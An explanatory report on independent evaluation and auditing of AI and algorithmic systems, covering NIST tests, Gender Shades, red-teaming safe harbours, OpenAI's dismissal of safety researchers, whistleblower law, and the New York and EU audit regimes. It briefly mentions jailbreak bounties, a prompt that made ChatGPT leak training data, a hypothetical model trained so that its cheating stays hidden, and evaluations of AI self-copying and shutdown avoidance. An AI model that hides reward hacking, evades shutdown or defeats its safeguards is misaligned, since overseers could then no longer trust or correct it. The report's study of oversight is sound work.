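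NIST also limits how often developers can submit software, usually to once every four months, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. The limit slows developers' efforts to tune their software to the test data, and saves computing power. NIST tests submissions in the order they arrive. Developers can't enter anonymously, according to NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*, and NIST publishes each result under the developer's name. A company could still submit three times in a year and advertise its best result, but anyone could look up the others.

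The tester publishes the rules before the test. The timetable in *CHEXIA-FACE Concept, Evaluation Plan and API* (Grother and Ngan, 2016) allowed three weeks between the draft and final plans, and another four before NIST accepted software, so developers could object before anyone knew who would gain from a change.

Because so many companies take part, NIST can find problems that are common across an industry. For a December 2019 report, NIST used more than 18 million images to measure how the results of nearly 200 algorithms from nearly 100 developers differed between demographic groups. Developers have a commercial reason to accept this scrutiny, since a NIST test is required or expected for many contracts, according to Biometric Update.

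Frontier AI is harder to test in this way. Face recognition has a clear right answer (two photographs either show the same person or they don't), and a developer can hand over its program. Frontier developers guard their models' weights much more closely, so testers usually have to send their tasks to be run on the developer's computers. ARC Prize calls its main test set "semi-private" for this reason, and relies on developers' promises to delete the tasks. The secure software that Anthropic and UK AISI have tried on small systems would bring AI testing closer to NIST's method if it worked at full scale.

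### Who should do the testing?

Developers will always run many tests themselves, because they need results while a model is still in training. They also know best how to get good performance from it. Their results are useful evidence about one model, but an outsider should check any figure they use to claim a lead over a rival or to justify a release.

Nonprofits can act quickly and change a test when it becomes too easy for new models. ARC Prize, a small nonprofit, has a detailed written policy. It publishes its testing software, bars staff with an interest in a developer from decisions about that developer, and publishes results within 30 days of a model's release. Outside academics review its methods, and it can remove results and ban a developer that manipulates the test. However, ARC Prize has announced donations from five frontier AI laboratories, and OpenAI's launch announcement includes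 praise for Astra from ARC Prize's president. Neither fact shows bias, but an administrator would look more impartial if it didn't praise the models it tests. ARC Prize's policy also caps the cost of a run at $10,000, while the Astra runs it published cost between $17,332 and $49,791. The extra spending may have been sensible, but a rule fixed in advance offers no protection if the administrator can make exceptions without explaining them.

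Industry consortia have more money and technical staff. MLCommons, whose members include large technology companies and academics, runs the MLPerf tests of how fast computers train and run AI models. The companies run the tests themselves under shared rules, and competitors review the results before publication. Rivals will catch one another's tricks, but they are less likely to insist on a test that would embarrass them all, so this arrangement suits speed tests better than safety tests. MLCommons also has a safety benchmark, AILuminate, which would be more credible if people from outside the industry had a real say in what it covers.

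Governments can pay for tests that no company wants and keep them running for decades. But UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, depend on voluntary agreements with developers for early access. Either institute can ask for more time, for a version without safeguards or for internal records, but it has no general power to demand them or to stop a release. CAISI is part of NIST, which sets standards and takes measurements but does not regulate AI companies. Other parts of a government may be able to act. The Decoder reported in the summer of 2026 that the US government was blocking Anthropic's Mythos 5 model.

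NIST's face recognition tests also work without legal force, because buyers want the results. Governments could similarly give frontier AI developers a strong reason to cooperate, without a new licensing system, by refusing to buy any model that has not gone through a public test.

Politicians also influence what government institutes study. The British and American institutes both had "Safety" in their names until 2025. When British ministers renamed theirs, they said it would concentrate on security and crime and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The American institute's new instructions included guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology and assessing rival countries' AI. That September, it published a comparison in which models from China's DeepSeek were less capable and less secure than American ones. The Commerce Secretary celebrated the result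 as proof of American dominance.

The finding may well be right, and outsiders can check much of it because DeepSeek publishes its weights. The problem is that a government with a stake in the AI race decided which comparison to make. A public administrator needs a secure budget, a published rule for choosing which models to test, and a duty to release results by a set date. NIST already has such a rule for face recognition. It tests software on a first-come, first-served basis, so officials don't decide whose software gets tested. Joint tests with other countries' institutes would also make it harder for any one government to steer the result.

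## Who are the critics, and what protects them?

NIST tested face recognition software for years without regularly checking whether it made more mistakes with some groups of people than with others. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini of MIT and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft, published Gender Shades, an audit that no company had asked for. It found that commercial face-analysis software made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) criticizes NIST's earlier failure to report such differences and credits the audit with helping to end it. In December 2019, NIST reported finding software that was up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men.

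An evaluator under contract studies what the contract covers, but a critic can choose a target without the company's permission, repeat a published test, and publish her results even when the company objects. She can also represent people who have to live with the effects of a product they didn't buy. American courts, for example, used a program called COMPAS to estimate how likely a defendant was to commit another crime. The courts were the customers, and the defendants had no say in how the maker tested the program. The news organisation ProPublica audited it in 2016 and, as Verma and colleagues recount, reported bias against defendants of colour.

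The price of this freedom is poor access. Most critics have only public records and an ordinary customer's queries.

### Why leave room for uninvited auditors?

Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Peggy Xu, Colleen Honigsberg and Daniel Ho wrote *Outsider Oversight* because they thought lawmakers were relying too heavily on audits that companies commission, pay for and control. Such audits tend to cover what worries regulators and customers. A firm that makes police software will test what officers need, though the people being policed may want something else. Companies also control what the public learns. HireVue, which sells hiring software, commissioned an audit, handled the publicity itself and made people sign a confidentiality agreement before they could read the results. Google dismissed researchers who had written critically about large language models, including Gebru, though Google says it accepted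 her resignation.

The paper compares 13 kinds of audit, from organic food labels to nursing homes, by who chooses the target, who picks and pays the auditor, what information the auditor can see, what qualifications she needs, and what happens after the audit. Every third-party system in the comparison gives auditors some access to confidential information, while outsiders who study AI usually lack it. The paper concludes that if the audited company selects and pays the auditor, sets her scope and need not act on her report, the result "may be functionally indistinguishable" from a company auditing itself.

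Raji and colleagues propose a board to oversee auditors and a national system through which anyone could report harm from an algorithm. Regulators could then direct auditors to the products with the most complaints. Complaints about American nursing homes predicted how the homes did at later inspections, which is some evidence that complaints are informative. But people in poor and minority neighbourhoods complain less about the state of their streets, so a regulator that relied only on complaints would neglect some of the people with the worst problems. Much of the evidence in Raji and colleagues' paper concerns appointed auditors, and its case for uninvited critics rests more on examples, of which Gender Shades is the best documented.

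### Did Gender Shades change the products?

Buolamwini and Gebru collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries, and sorted them by gender and skin type. In 2017, they used the photographs to test gender classification software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. Each company's software misclassified at most 0.8 per cent of the lighter-skinned men. Buolamwini and Gebru sent the companies the results before publishing them.

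Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos.

| Company | Named in the first audit | Errors on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Errors on darker-skinned women, 2018 | Errors on lighter-skinned men, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.5% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% |
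| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 0.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 0.0% |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months of the first audit's publication, with the largest improvements for the group the audit had shown they were failing. The two unnamed companies did worse than all three, which suggests that public criticism led the named companies to improve.

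The comparison can't prove that the audit caused the improvement. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so their software might have improved just as fast from a worse start. Buolamwini and Gebru did not choose the companies at random, and the three they named may already have been working on better versions. Accuracy for darker-skinned women also had the most room for improvement. In 2018, the error rates of IBM and Kairos for this group differed by only 5.5 percentage points, much less than those of IBM and Microsoft, both of which the audit had named. The named companies knew the test by the second round, so part of their improvement might not extend to other photographs. Still, it would be quite a coincidence if three companies had independently fixed the same long-standing weakness in the months around an audit that exposed it.

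### What can a company do to a critic?

A company's simplest response to a critic is to close the critic's account. In August 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising with data from volunteers, saying that their methods broke its privacy rules. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, banned the film artist Reid Southen while he was testing whether it reproduced copyrighted characters. Most AI companies' terms of service forbid users to get around safeguards, which safety researchers often have to do. A company can enforce those terms in minutes without going to court.

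Lawsuits are rarer but more frightening. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes access to a computer without authorisation, and researchers have long worried that breaking a website's terms might count. In 2020 a federal court held in *Sandvig v. Barr* that it did not. The case concerned academics who wanted to use false profiles to test job sites for discrimination. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but a test for racial bias may not count as security research. Copyright law also restricts getting around digital locks. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption for research into bias and other harmful output from AI, partly because it thought the researchers' real obstacle was the companies' control of their own platforms.

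*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that developers promise not to sue researchers, or suspend their accounts, if they test systems in good faith and follow rules for reporting what they find. The promise not to suspend accounts is harder to keep, because a researcher trying to extract instructions for a poison looks the same to the developer as someone who intends to use them. The paper therefore suggests that universities or nonprofits could vouch for researchers in advance, and that anyone whose account is suspended should get reasons and an appeal. If the developer alone decided who was acting in good faith, it could still exclude its harshest critics.

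Researchers also need to know where to send what they find. At a workshop in October 2024, Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind described his procedure for disclosing AI flaws as "write research paper, upload to arXiv", according to the Princeton technology blog Freedom to Tinker. He had come from software security, which has settled rules on whom to tell and when. With an AI model, it isn't obvious whether to tell only the developer or also the many companies that have built products on it. At the same workshop, Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face presented a scheme for coordinated disclosure of AI flaws, with a process for adjudicating disputes over them.

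Longpre, Ghosh and other researchers developed the idea in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). They propose a standard form for reporting flaws, and a disclosure programme at every developer, which would cover more than security and include a safe harbour. They also propose a coordination centre to pass each report to everyone the flaw affects, because a prompt that defeats one company's safeguards often works on another's.

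Developers have mostly adopted narrower schemes. In August 2024, Anthropic began inviting selected researchers to attack its safeguards before release, and offered up to $15,000 for a method that worked across many dangerous subjects. In 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 for a single prompt that defeated all its biology safeguards, and required participants to sign a confidentiality agreement. These bounties give researchers permission and money, and help developers find faults to fix. But the developer chooses the subject and the participants, and researchers who can't publish their findings work more like contractors than critics.

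European law goes further for social media. Under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, researchers can apply for internal data from online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, if they need it to study risks to society. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. Since 29 October 2025, they have applied through a national regulator. A platform has 15 days to ask for changes to protect its trade secrets or security. It must suggest another way to provide the data, and the regulator decides. No such neutral party decides what Anthropic or OpenAI may redact from an embedded evaluator's report.

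A separate part of the article covers data that is already public, and that part is also open to researchers at nonprofits. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing research on public data. But the article applies to an AI model only when the model is part of a platform or search engine large enough to qualify, so nobody can use it to demand the training records of a model that a developer sells to businesses.

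### The dismissals at OpenAI

Employees can see what outside critics can't, but their employer can dismiss them. OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff on 1 October 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Jasmine Wang was a programme manager.

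The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal report, republished by the Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. In the summer, Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies avoid designs that let a model reason at length without writing down its steps. Balesni shared it inside OpenAI and wrote a similar one. He says he was authorised to discuss it with Greenblatt and that he removed company secrets before sending it. Korbak, as OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation, wrote to Greenblatt on OpenAI's internal messaging system and on Signal, an encrypted app.

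On 1 September, The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that showed less of its thinking. While looking for the source, OpenAI's security staff called in Balesni, Korbak, Wang and others, and asked those three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. They found that some of the chats with him had disappearing messages switched on. About a week later, OpenAI dismissed all three in separate meetings at the same hour. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to reporters.

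The researchers published a letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees on 8 October, and OpenAI answered the next day. The accounts below come from the Journal's report, Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026), The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) and Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*.

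| Point in dispute | The researchers | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| The reason for the dismissals | OpenAI told Korbak that it was how he communicated with METR, Balesni that he spoke too much to outside safety groups, and Wang that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email | All three broke clear policies on sensitive information, in a "pattern of misconduct" |
| Whether secrets left the company | All three deny sharing any with outsiders | They "mishandled sensitive information", which OpenAI has not described |
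| The Signal chats | Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice | It had not approved Signal, but this was not the only reason |
| The executive's email | Wang had asked OpenAI to remove her access nearly a year earlier, opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it | The access itself was not the problem |
| The role of safety concerns | Korbak and Balesni believe that their safety work was the real reason | It has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns |

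OpenAI also says that it found a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter". Outsiders can't test that claim without the evidence, which OpenAI may have good legal reasons to keep private. The deleted messages might have cleared the researchers or confirmed the suspicion. An independent investigator who could read the company's file and hear the researchers would be much better placed to judge. Nolan (2026) argues in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that, for now, AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

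The dismissals can discourage other employees whichever account is true. CNBC reports that Balesni said his former colleagues were afraid the company would search their phones for messages to outsiders. An employee who knows only that three people lost their jobs after dealing with METR will probably avoid METR. The researchers' letter, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety groups, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". A written rule naming the approved channels and the forbidden subjects would protect OpenAI's secrets as well as its staff.

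The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to drop METR. OpenAI did not drop METR, but it restricted which employees could discuss confidential matters with Apollo Research. Raji and colleagues describe a study of PwC's factory audits, which missed major violations partly because managers had screened the information and interviews beforehand.

### What the law does for insiders

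Employees at AI companies have lost their jobs in similar disputes before. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recall in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them. Those laws protect people who report illegal acts, but most of the risks that worried the signatories did not involve breaking the law.

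California tried to fill this gap with Senate Bill 53, signed on 29 September 2025. The law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). It forbids them to punish a covered employee who reports a breach of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the danger involves no breach. A risk is catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. The employee can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate or correct the problem. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates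 on the company's response.

Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to the bill narrowed these protections. The law covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, a definition that Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* calls "quite narrow". An engineer who builds the training software and notices something alarming might not qualify. Outside evaluators get no protection from retaliation, even when they help a government investigation, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. Tech Policy Press also criticises the lack of compensatory and punitive damages, which makes it cheaper for a company to break the law.

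The Larkfield engineer knows about the two training stages that penalised talk of cheating. If the company publicly denies them and her job is to assess the relevant risks, SB 53 protects her when she tells the attorney general that Larkfield has made a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, because the law forbids such statements. It does not protect her if she tells an embedded evaluator or a journalist. The public may not learn of her report either, since the California Legislature exempted these reports from the state's public records law. That secrecy makes it safer for her to come forward, but someone in government then has to act on what she says.

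*More on SB 53* considers the existing protections in California's general whistleblower law significant. That law covers more employees but mainly helps those who report illegal acts. A bill in Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Whistleblower Protection Act, would cover current and former employees and independent contractors. It would also protect people who report that a company failed to respond properly to a specific danger. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 and tried to fast-track it in September 2026, but it was still pending in November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

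### When critics are wrong, or help an attacker

Developers have two reasonable objections to giving critics more freedom. The first is that publishing a flaw can help criminals. Software researchers deal with this by telling the company privately and publishing after a fixed period, often 90 days. Carlini and his colleagues did the same in 2023 after finding that asking ChatGPT to repeat a word forever made it reveal parts of its training data. They told OpenAI at the end of August and published in late November. This approach works less well when a developer can't fix the flaw in time, or when anyone can download the model, because nobody can recall the copies. For a flaw that would help someone make a biological weapon, it seems right to publish that the flaw exists and how serious it is, but to give instructions for exploiting it only to developers and the authorities.

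Critics can also be partial or mistaken. In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group, used Amazon's Rekognition software to compare members of Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs, and the software falsely matched 28 of the members. The ACLU had used the default setting, which reported any match with at least 80 per cent confidence. Amazon replied that police should use 99 per cent. Both had a point, since some police forces might well have used the default too, but the number of false matches depended on a setting that favoured the ACLU's case. Raji and colleagues note that Clearview AI, which sells face recognition built on photographs taken from the internet, later advertised itself as "100% accurate" by the ACLU's method, though this did not address the lawsuits over how it had obtained the photographs.

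More critics also means more false alarms by chance. If 20 groups each test a harmless model for a different fault, and each test has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. Newspapers will probably report that result and ignore the other 19, just as a developer might publish only the best of its 27 variants. Critics should therefore meet the standards they ask of developers, including disclosing who funds them and how many tests they ran.

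### How does a challenge get an answer?

The dispute over COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, shows how a reply can add to a critic's findings. ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had labelled 45 per cent of Black defendants and 23 per cent of white defendants as higher risk. Northpointe, which made the program, answered that a high score was about equally reliable for both groups. Because ProPublica had published its data, other researchers could check both claims, and they found both largely true.

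Mathematicians and statisticians then proved that such a conflict is generally unavoidable when groups reoffend at different rates. For example, suppose a program is used on two invented groups of 1,000 people, and in each group it catches 60 per cent of those who will reoffend and is right about 60 per cent of the people it flags. In the first group, 500 people reoffend. The program catches 300 of them and flags 500 people in all, so it wrongly flags 200 of the 500 who do not reoffend, or 40 per cent. In the second group, 300 people reoffend. The program catches 180 of them and flags 300 people in all, so it wrongly flags 120 of the 700 who do not reoffend, or 17 per cent. The program is equally reliable for both groups by Northpointe's measure but unfair by ProPublica's. Courts still had to decide which kind of fairness they wanted, but they could now see that no adjustment to the program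 would deliver both.

A right of reply works best with a deadline and a duty to give reasons. If an academic showed that Larkfield's model completed 60 per cent of the simulated break-ins with three attempts each, Larkfield might have 30 days to accept the result, show an error in it, or explain why one attempt is the right measure. It would then record any change in a public log, with the old and new figures and the reason. A company could still answer evasively, so someone independent of both sides should rule on whether it had dealt with the objection. Ghosh's proposed adjudication process could do this for flaws, but most evaluations have no such process.

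September's open letter requested several evaluators. They can also settle a dispute if they examine the same question by different methods. Suppose each has a 60 per cent chance of finding a particular fault. If three work independently, at least one will find it 94 per cent of the time (1 − 0.4³). But if they use the same tasks and assumptions, they will tend to miss the same faults, and their agreement will look more convincing than it should.

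Opponents can also design a study together, which psychologists call adversarial collaboration. Daniel Kahneman had found that day-to-day happiness stopped rising above an income of about $75,000, and Matthew Killingsworth had found that it kept rising. They reanalysed the data together, with Barbara Mellers as referee, and in 2023 reported a pattern that neither had found alone. Happiness levelled off only among the least happy fifth or so of people, so each had been partly right.

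Such cooperation does not always bring agreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) brought together 22 people who were either very worried about an AI catastrophe by 2100 or sceptical of one. After two months of discussion, the worried group's median estimate fell from 25 to 20 per cent, and the sceptics' barely moved from 0.1 per cent. But the two groups identified questions whose answers should bring their estimates closer together. One of the most useful was whether METR or a similar evaluator would conclude before 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

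## What happened where the law already required audits?

New York City requires audits of hiring tools, and the European Union requires audits of the largest online platforms. Both laws have been in force long enough for outsiders to study the audit reports and what regulators did with them.

### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York's city council passed Local Law 144 in 2021, and the city began enforcing it in July 2023. An employer may use an automated tool to screen applicants, or staff seeking promotion, only if an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants about the tool at least ten business days before using it. *Local Law 144 of 2021* (City of New York, 2021) sets fines of up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful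 use is a separate violation.

The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, set out the required calculation in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). The auditor works out the share of each group that the tool selected, and divides it by the share for the most selected group. The result is the impact ratio. Here is an invented example with 1,000 applicants:

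| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 300 | 150 | 50% | 1.00 |
| White women | 300 | 141 | 47% | 0.94 |
| Black men | 200 | 90 | 45% | 0.90 |
| Black women | 200 | 76 | 38% | 0.76 |

American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. In this example, the ratio is 0.90 for all women compared with all men, and 0.86 for all Black applicants compared with all white applicants. An auditor who checked sex and race only separately would miss the low ratio for Black women, so it matters that the department also requires ratios for combined groups.

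Some tools score applicants without selecting any. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. But if an employer interviews only the top tenth, those shares can be similar even though hardly anyone from one group gets an interview.

Local Law 144 sets no passing score for audits. Under the department's guidance, employers do not have to act on the audit results, according to National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*.

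The auditor must never have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool. During the audit, she may not work for the employer or the vendor, or have a financial interest in either. But the employer can choose and pay her, and someone who left the vendor last month could audit a tool she had not worked on. As *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out, the rules also leave the auditor to decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

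### Why a missing audit proves so little

The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives a CV score 51 per cent of the weight and an interview 49 per cent needs an audit, but apparently not if it weights them equally. Outsiders can't see these weights, and the employer decides for itself whether the law applies.

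For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in the autumn of 2023, spending up to half an hour on each, as a keen job seeker might. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit. The sample was mostly employers that hire Cornell University students, so it is weaker evidence about low-wage work.

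The other 95 per cent may or may not have broken the law. An employer with no audit on its website might not use such a tool, or might have decided, rightly or wrongly, that the law doesn't cover it. It might also be using the tool unlawfully while it looks for an auditor, or withholding an audit with bad results. Wright and colleagues call this uncertain status "null compliance". They could count the employers that had complied but not those that had failed to comply. When they wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 said the law did not apply to them. One had chosen not to use its tools for jobs in New York, so the law may have had some effect that can't be seen by counting audits.

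Employers have a strong reason to hide a bad result, because a low ratio could help an applicant sue for discrimination. Wright and colleagues put the maximum city fine at $547,500 a year and note that a lawsuit could cost much more. Auditors interviewed for *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) said some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on a practice's discriminatory effect, regardless of the employer's intent. But a New York State law signed that December expressly allows such claims, so employers still have a reason to hide bad results.

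The published audits therefore probably make hiring tools look fairer than they are. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the study by Wright and colleagues were below 0.8, although auditors had told Groves and colleagues that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would break the four-fifths rule. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, later collected 116 audits, published in 44 reports, and found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53 per cent of the audits. The two studies' figures differ partly because one audit can contain dozens of ratios and needs only one below 0.8 to count towards the 53 per cent.

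Gerchick and colleagues also found that 83 per cent of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose 50 more people in the example above had not stated theirs. If all 50 were Black women and the tool rejected every one, the impact ratio for Black women would fall from 0.76 to 0.61. If it selected them all, the ratio would rise to 1.01. When Gerchick and colleagues assumed the worst for each group in turn in this way, they found that 70 per cent of the ratios they could check might really have been below 0.8. The figure fell to 28 per cent when they assumed that the missing applicants resembled the others.

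The rules allow made-up test data when an employer has too few records, and 16 per cent of the audit reports used it instead of data from real applicants. In one case, the auditor generated the applicants' scores at random. Random scores tend to show similar results for every group, however biased the tool is.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective" after a review covering July 2023 to June 2025. The department had mostly waited for complaints and received two, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a blog post from an IT company. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75 per cent of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. The department had checked the published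 audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department could have consulted the city's technology office but did not.

The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Under a new commissioner, it has set up a division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists. *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale's survey of the department's recent enforcement, describes a $131.5 million settlement with the delivery company DoorDash but no penalty under Local Law 144.

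### How a narrow audit becomes a broad claim

The hiring software company HireVue commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA before New York required such audits. ORCAA's report, *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020), covers HireVue's pre-built assessments for people early in their careers, including students recruited on campus. In a press release the next month, HireVue (2021) quoted the audit as concluding that its assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". The release named the assessment ORCAA had examined, but called it "a representative use case".

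Alex Engler, who had read the report, argued in an article republished by Low (2021) that a partial quotation and misleading phrasing made it seem as though ORCAA had broadly cleared HireVue's many assessments. HireVue later told HR Brew that it had sought outside evaluations partly to build trust and wanted to be transparent (*What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean*, 2022). It may well have been sincere, but a reader who saw only the quotation would have learned nothing about the products ORCAA had not examined.

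Critics call this audit-washing, the use of a weak, narrow or ill-defined audit to make a product or company look more trustworthy than the evidence justifies. Goodman and Trehu (2022), in *AI Audit Washing and Accountability*, trace the problem partly to the word "audit", which can refer to anything from a company's own checklist to a deep outside investigation. They warn that a poor audit can deflect attention from the harm it should have exposed. Audit-washing doesn't require anyone to lie. Even if ORCAA's work was entirely sound, HireVue's description of it could still be misleading, so auditors need the right to correct their clients in public.

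Legal requirements for audits have not stopped companies from claiming that their tools are unbiased. Gerchick and colleagues quote a vendor that said its New York audit had ensured that its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", though the public version of the audit did not seem to include the number of applicants in each group. One auditor said tools had "passed" even when demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

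HireVue's tools also appear in the New York audits. Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seemed to share results from the same analyses. The rules let employers pool their data, which helps when each has few applicants. But someone applying to JetBlue can't tell from pooled figures how JetBlue's use of the tool affects people like her.

### Europe's yearly audits of large platforms

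Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms and search engines. The platform pays for the audit, as the text in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* shows, and chooses the auditor, but the independence rules are stricter than New York's. An audit firm may not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to do so for the next 12. It can't audit the same platform for more than ten years running, or accept a fee that depends on the result.

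Most platforms chose a large accounting firm. Google and Meta, for example, hired EY. X hired FTI Consulting, and Wikipedia's operator hired Holistic AI, a specialist that also produced a fifth of the New York reports in Gerchick and colleagues' collection.

Europe avoided null compliance because the European Commission decides which services are large enough to need an audit and publishes their names, so anyone can see who owes a report. All 19 services in the first round published one by the end of 2024. Six more platforms joined for the second round, and KPMG (2026) found that two of them, Temu and XNXX, had not published a report by December 2025. They may have had a good reason, but outsiders could tell that the reports were missing.

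In the first round, 18 of the 19 services received an adverse or qualified opinion, according to Compact's *From regulation to reality*, an article by staff of KPMG, which also audits platforms. This sounds worse than it is, because under the European Commission's rules a negative conclusion on one obligation makes the overall opinion negative. Deloitte's *Spotlight on Year 1 DSA Audit Outcomes* counts 178 obligations. A platform with a 98 per cent chance of meeting each one, independently of the others, would still have about a 97 per cent chance of failing at least one (1 − 0.98¹⁷⁸). Readers therefore learn much more from the conclusions on individual obligations than from the overall opinion.

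The negative opinions also show that auditors who depend on a client's fees will sometimes criticise the client. But a platform loses little from a bad opinion when almost all its rivals have one too, and auditors can more easily report a missing form than a product that harms children. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* criticises the auditors for seeming reluctant to interpret the law or to assess serious risks to society in any depth, especially risks from systems that recommend posts and videos.

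The law tells platforms to reduce risks to elections, public health and children, among others, without saying how much reduction is enough. Auditors and platforms therefore had to supply their own benchmarks, and some reports disclosed benchmarks that the platform had defined. An auditor who accepts the platform's benchmark can't show that it is too weak, though publishing it lets critics challenge it. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026), a study of all 19 first-round reports, found significant difficulties in how auditors did the seemingly simpler job of verifying the platforms' transparency practices.

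A platform that receives a negative opinion has a month to answer the auditor's recommendations in a report. The auditor can't force it to change anything, but if the platform rejects a recommendation, it must explain why and describe any other steps it will take to fix the problem. Critics of AI evaluations have no such right to a reasoned answer, although here the audited company is the one replying.

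The European Commission can fine a platform up to 6 per cent of its worldwide yearly turnover. Gjorgjiev, de Vries and van Rietschoten (2026) describe tougher enforcement in 2025, when the Commission fined X and obtained binding commitments from TikTok. It had opened both investigations before the first audit reports came out, so these cases are poor evidence that the audits lead to enforcement.

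### Which lessons apply to frontier models?

New York's worst problem should be easy to avoid in frontier AI, because only a handful of companies build the most capable models and a regulator could publish a list of them, as the Commission does for platforms. The law would still have to specify which of a company's models and activities the audit covers. Otherwise, a developer could have one product audited, as HireVue did, and let people assume the result applied to the rest.

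New York also placed the audit duty on employers, most of whom rent their tools from vendors. The employer and its auditor usually can't see the vendor's training data or how the tool works internally. An audit requirement for frontier developers would apply to the companies that have this information.

Frontier auditing could also adopt a public archive. New York employers can post audits anywhere on their own websites, and some replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours finding and copying the reports. They want employers to send every audit to the regulator, which would publish them all in one place and keep the old ones. Requiring companies to file their audits would also make it harder for them to hide a bad result.

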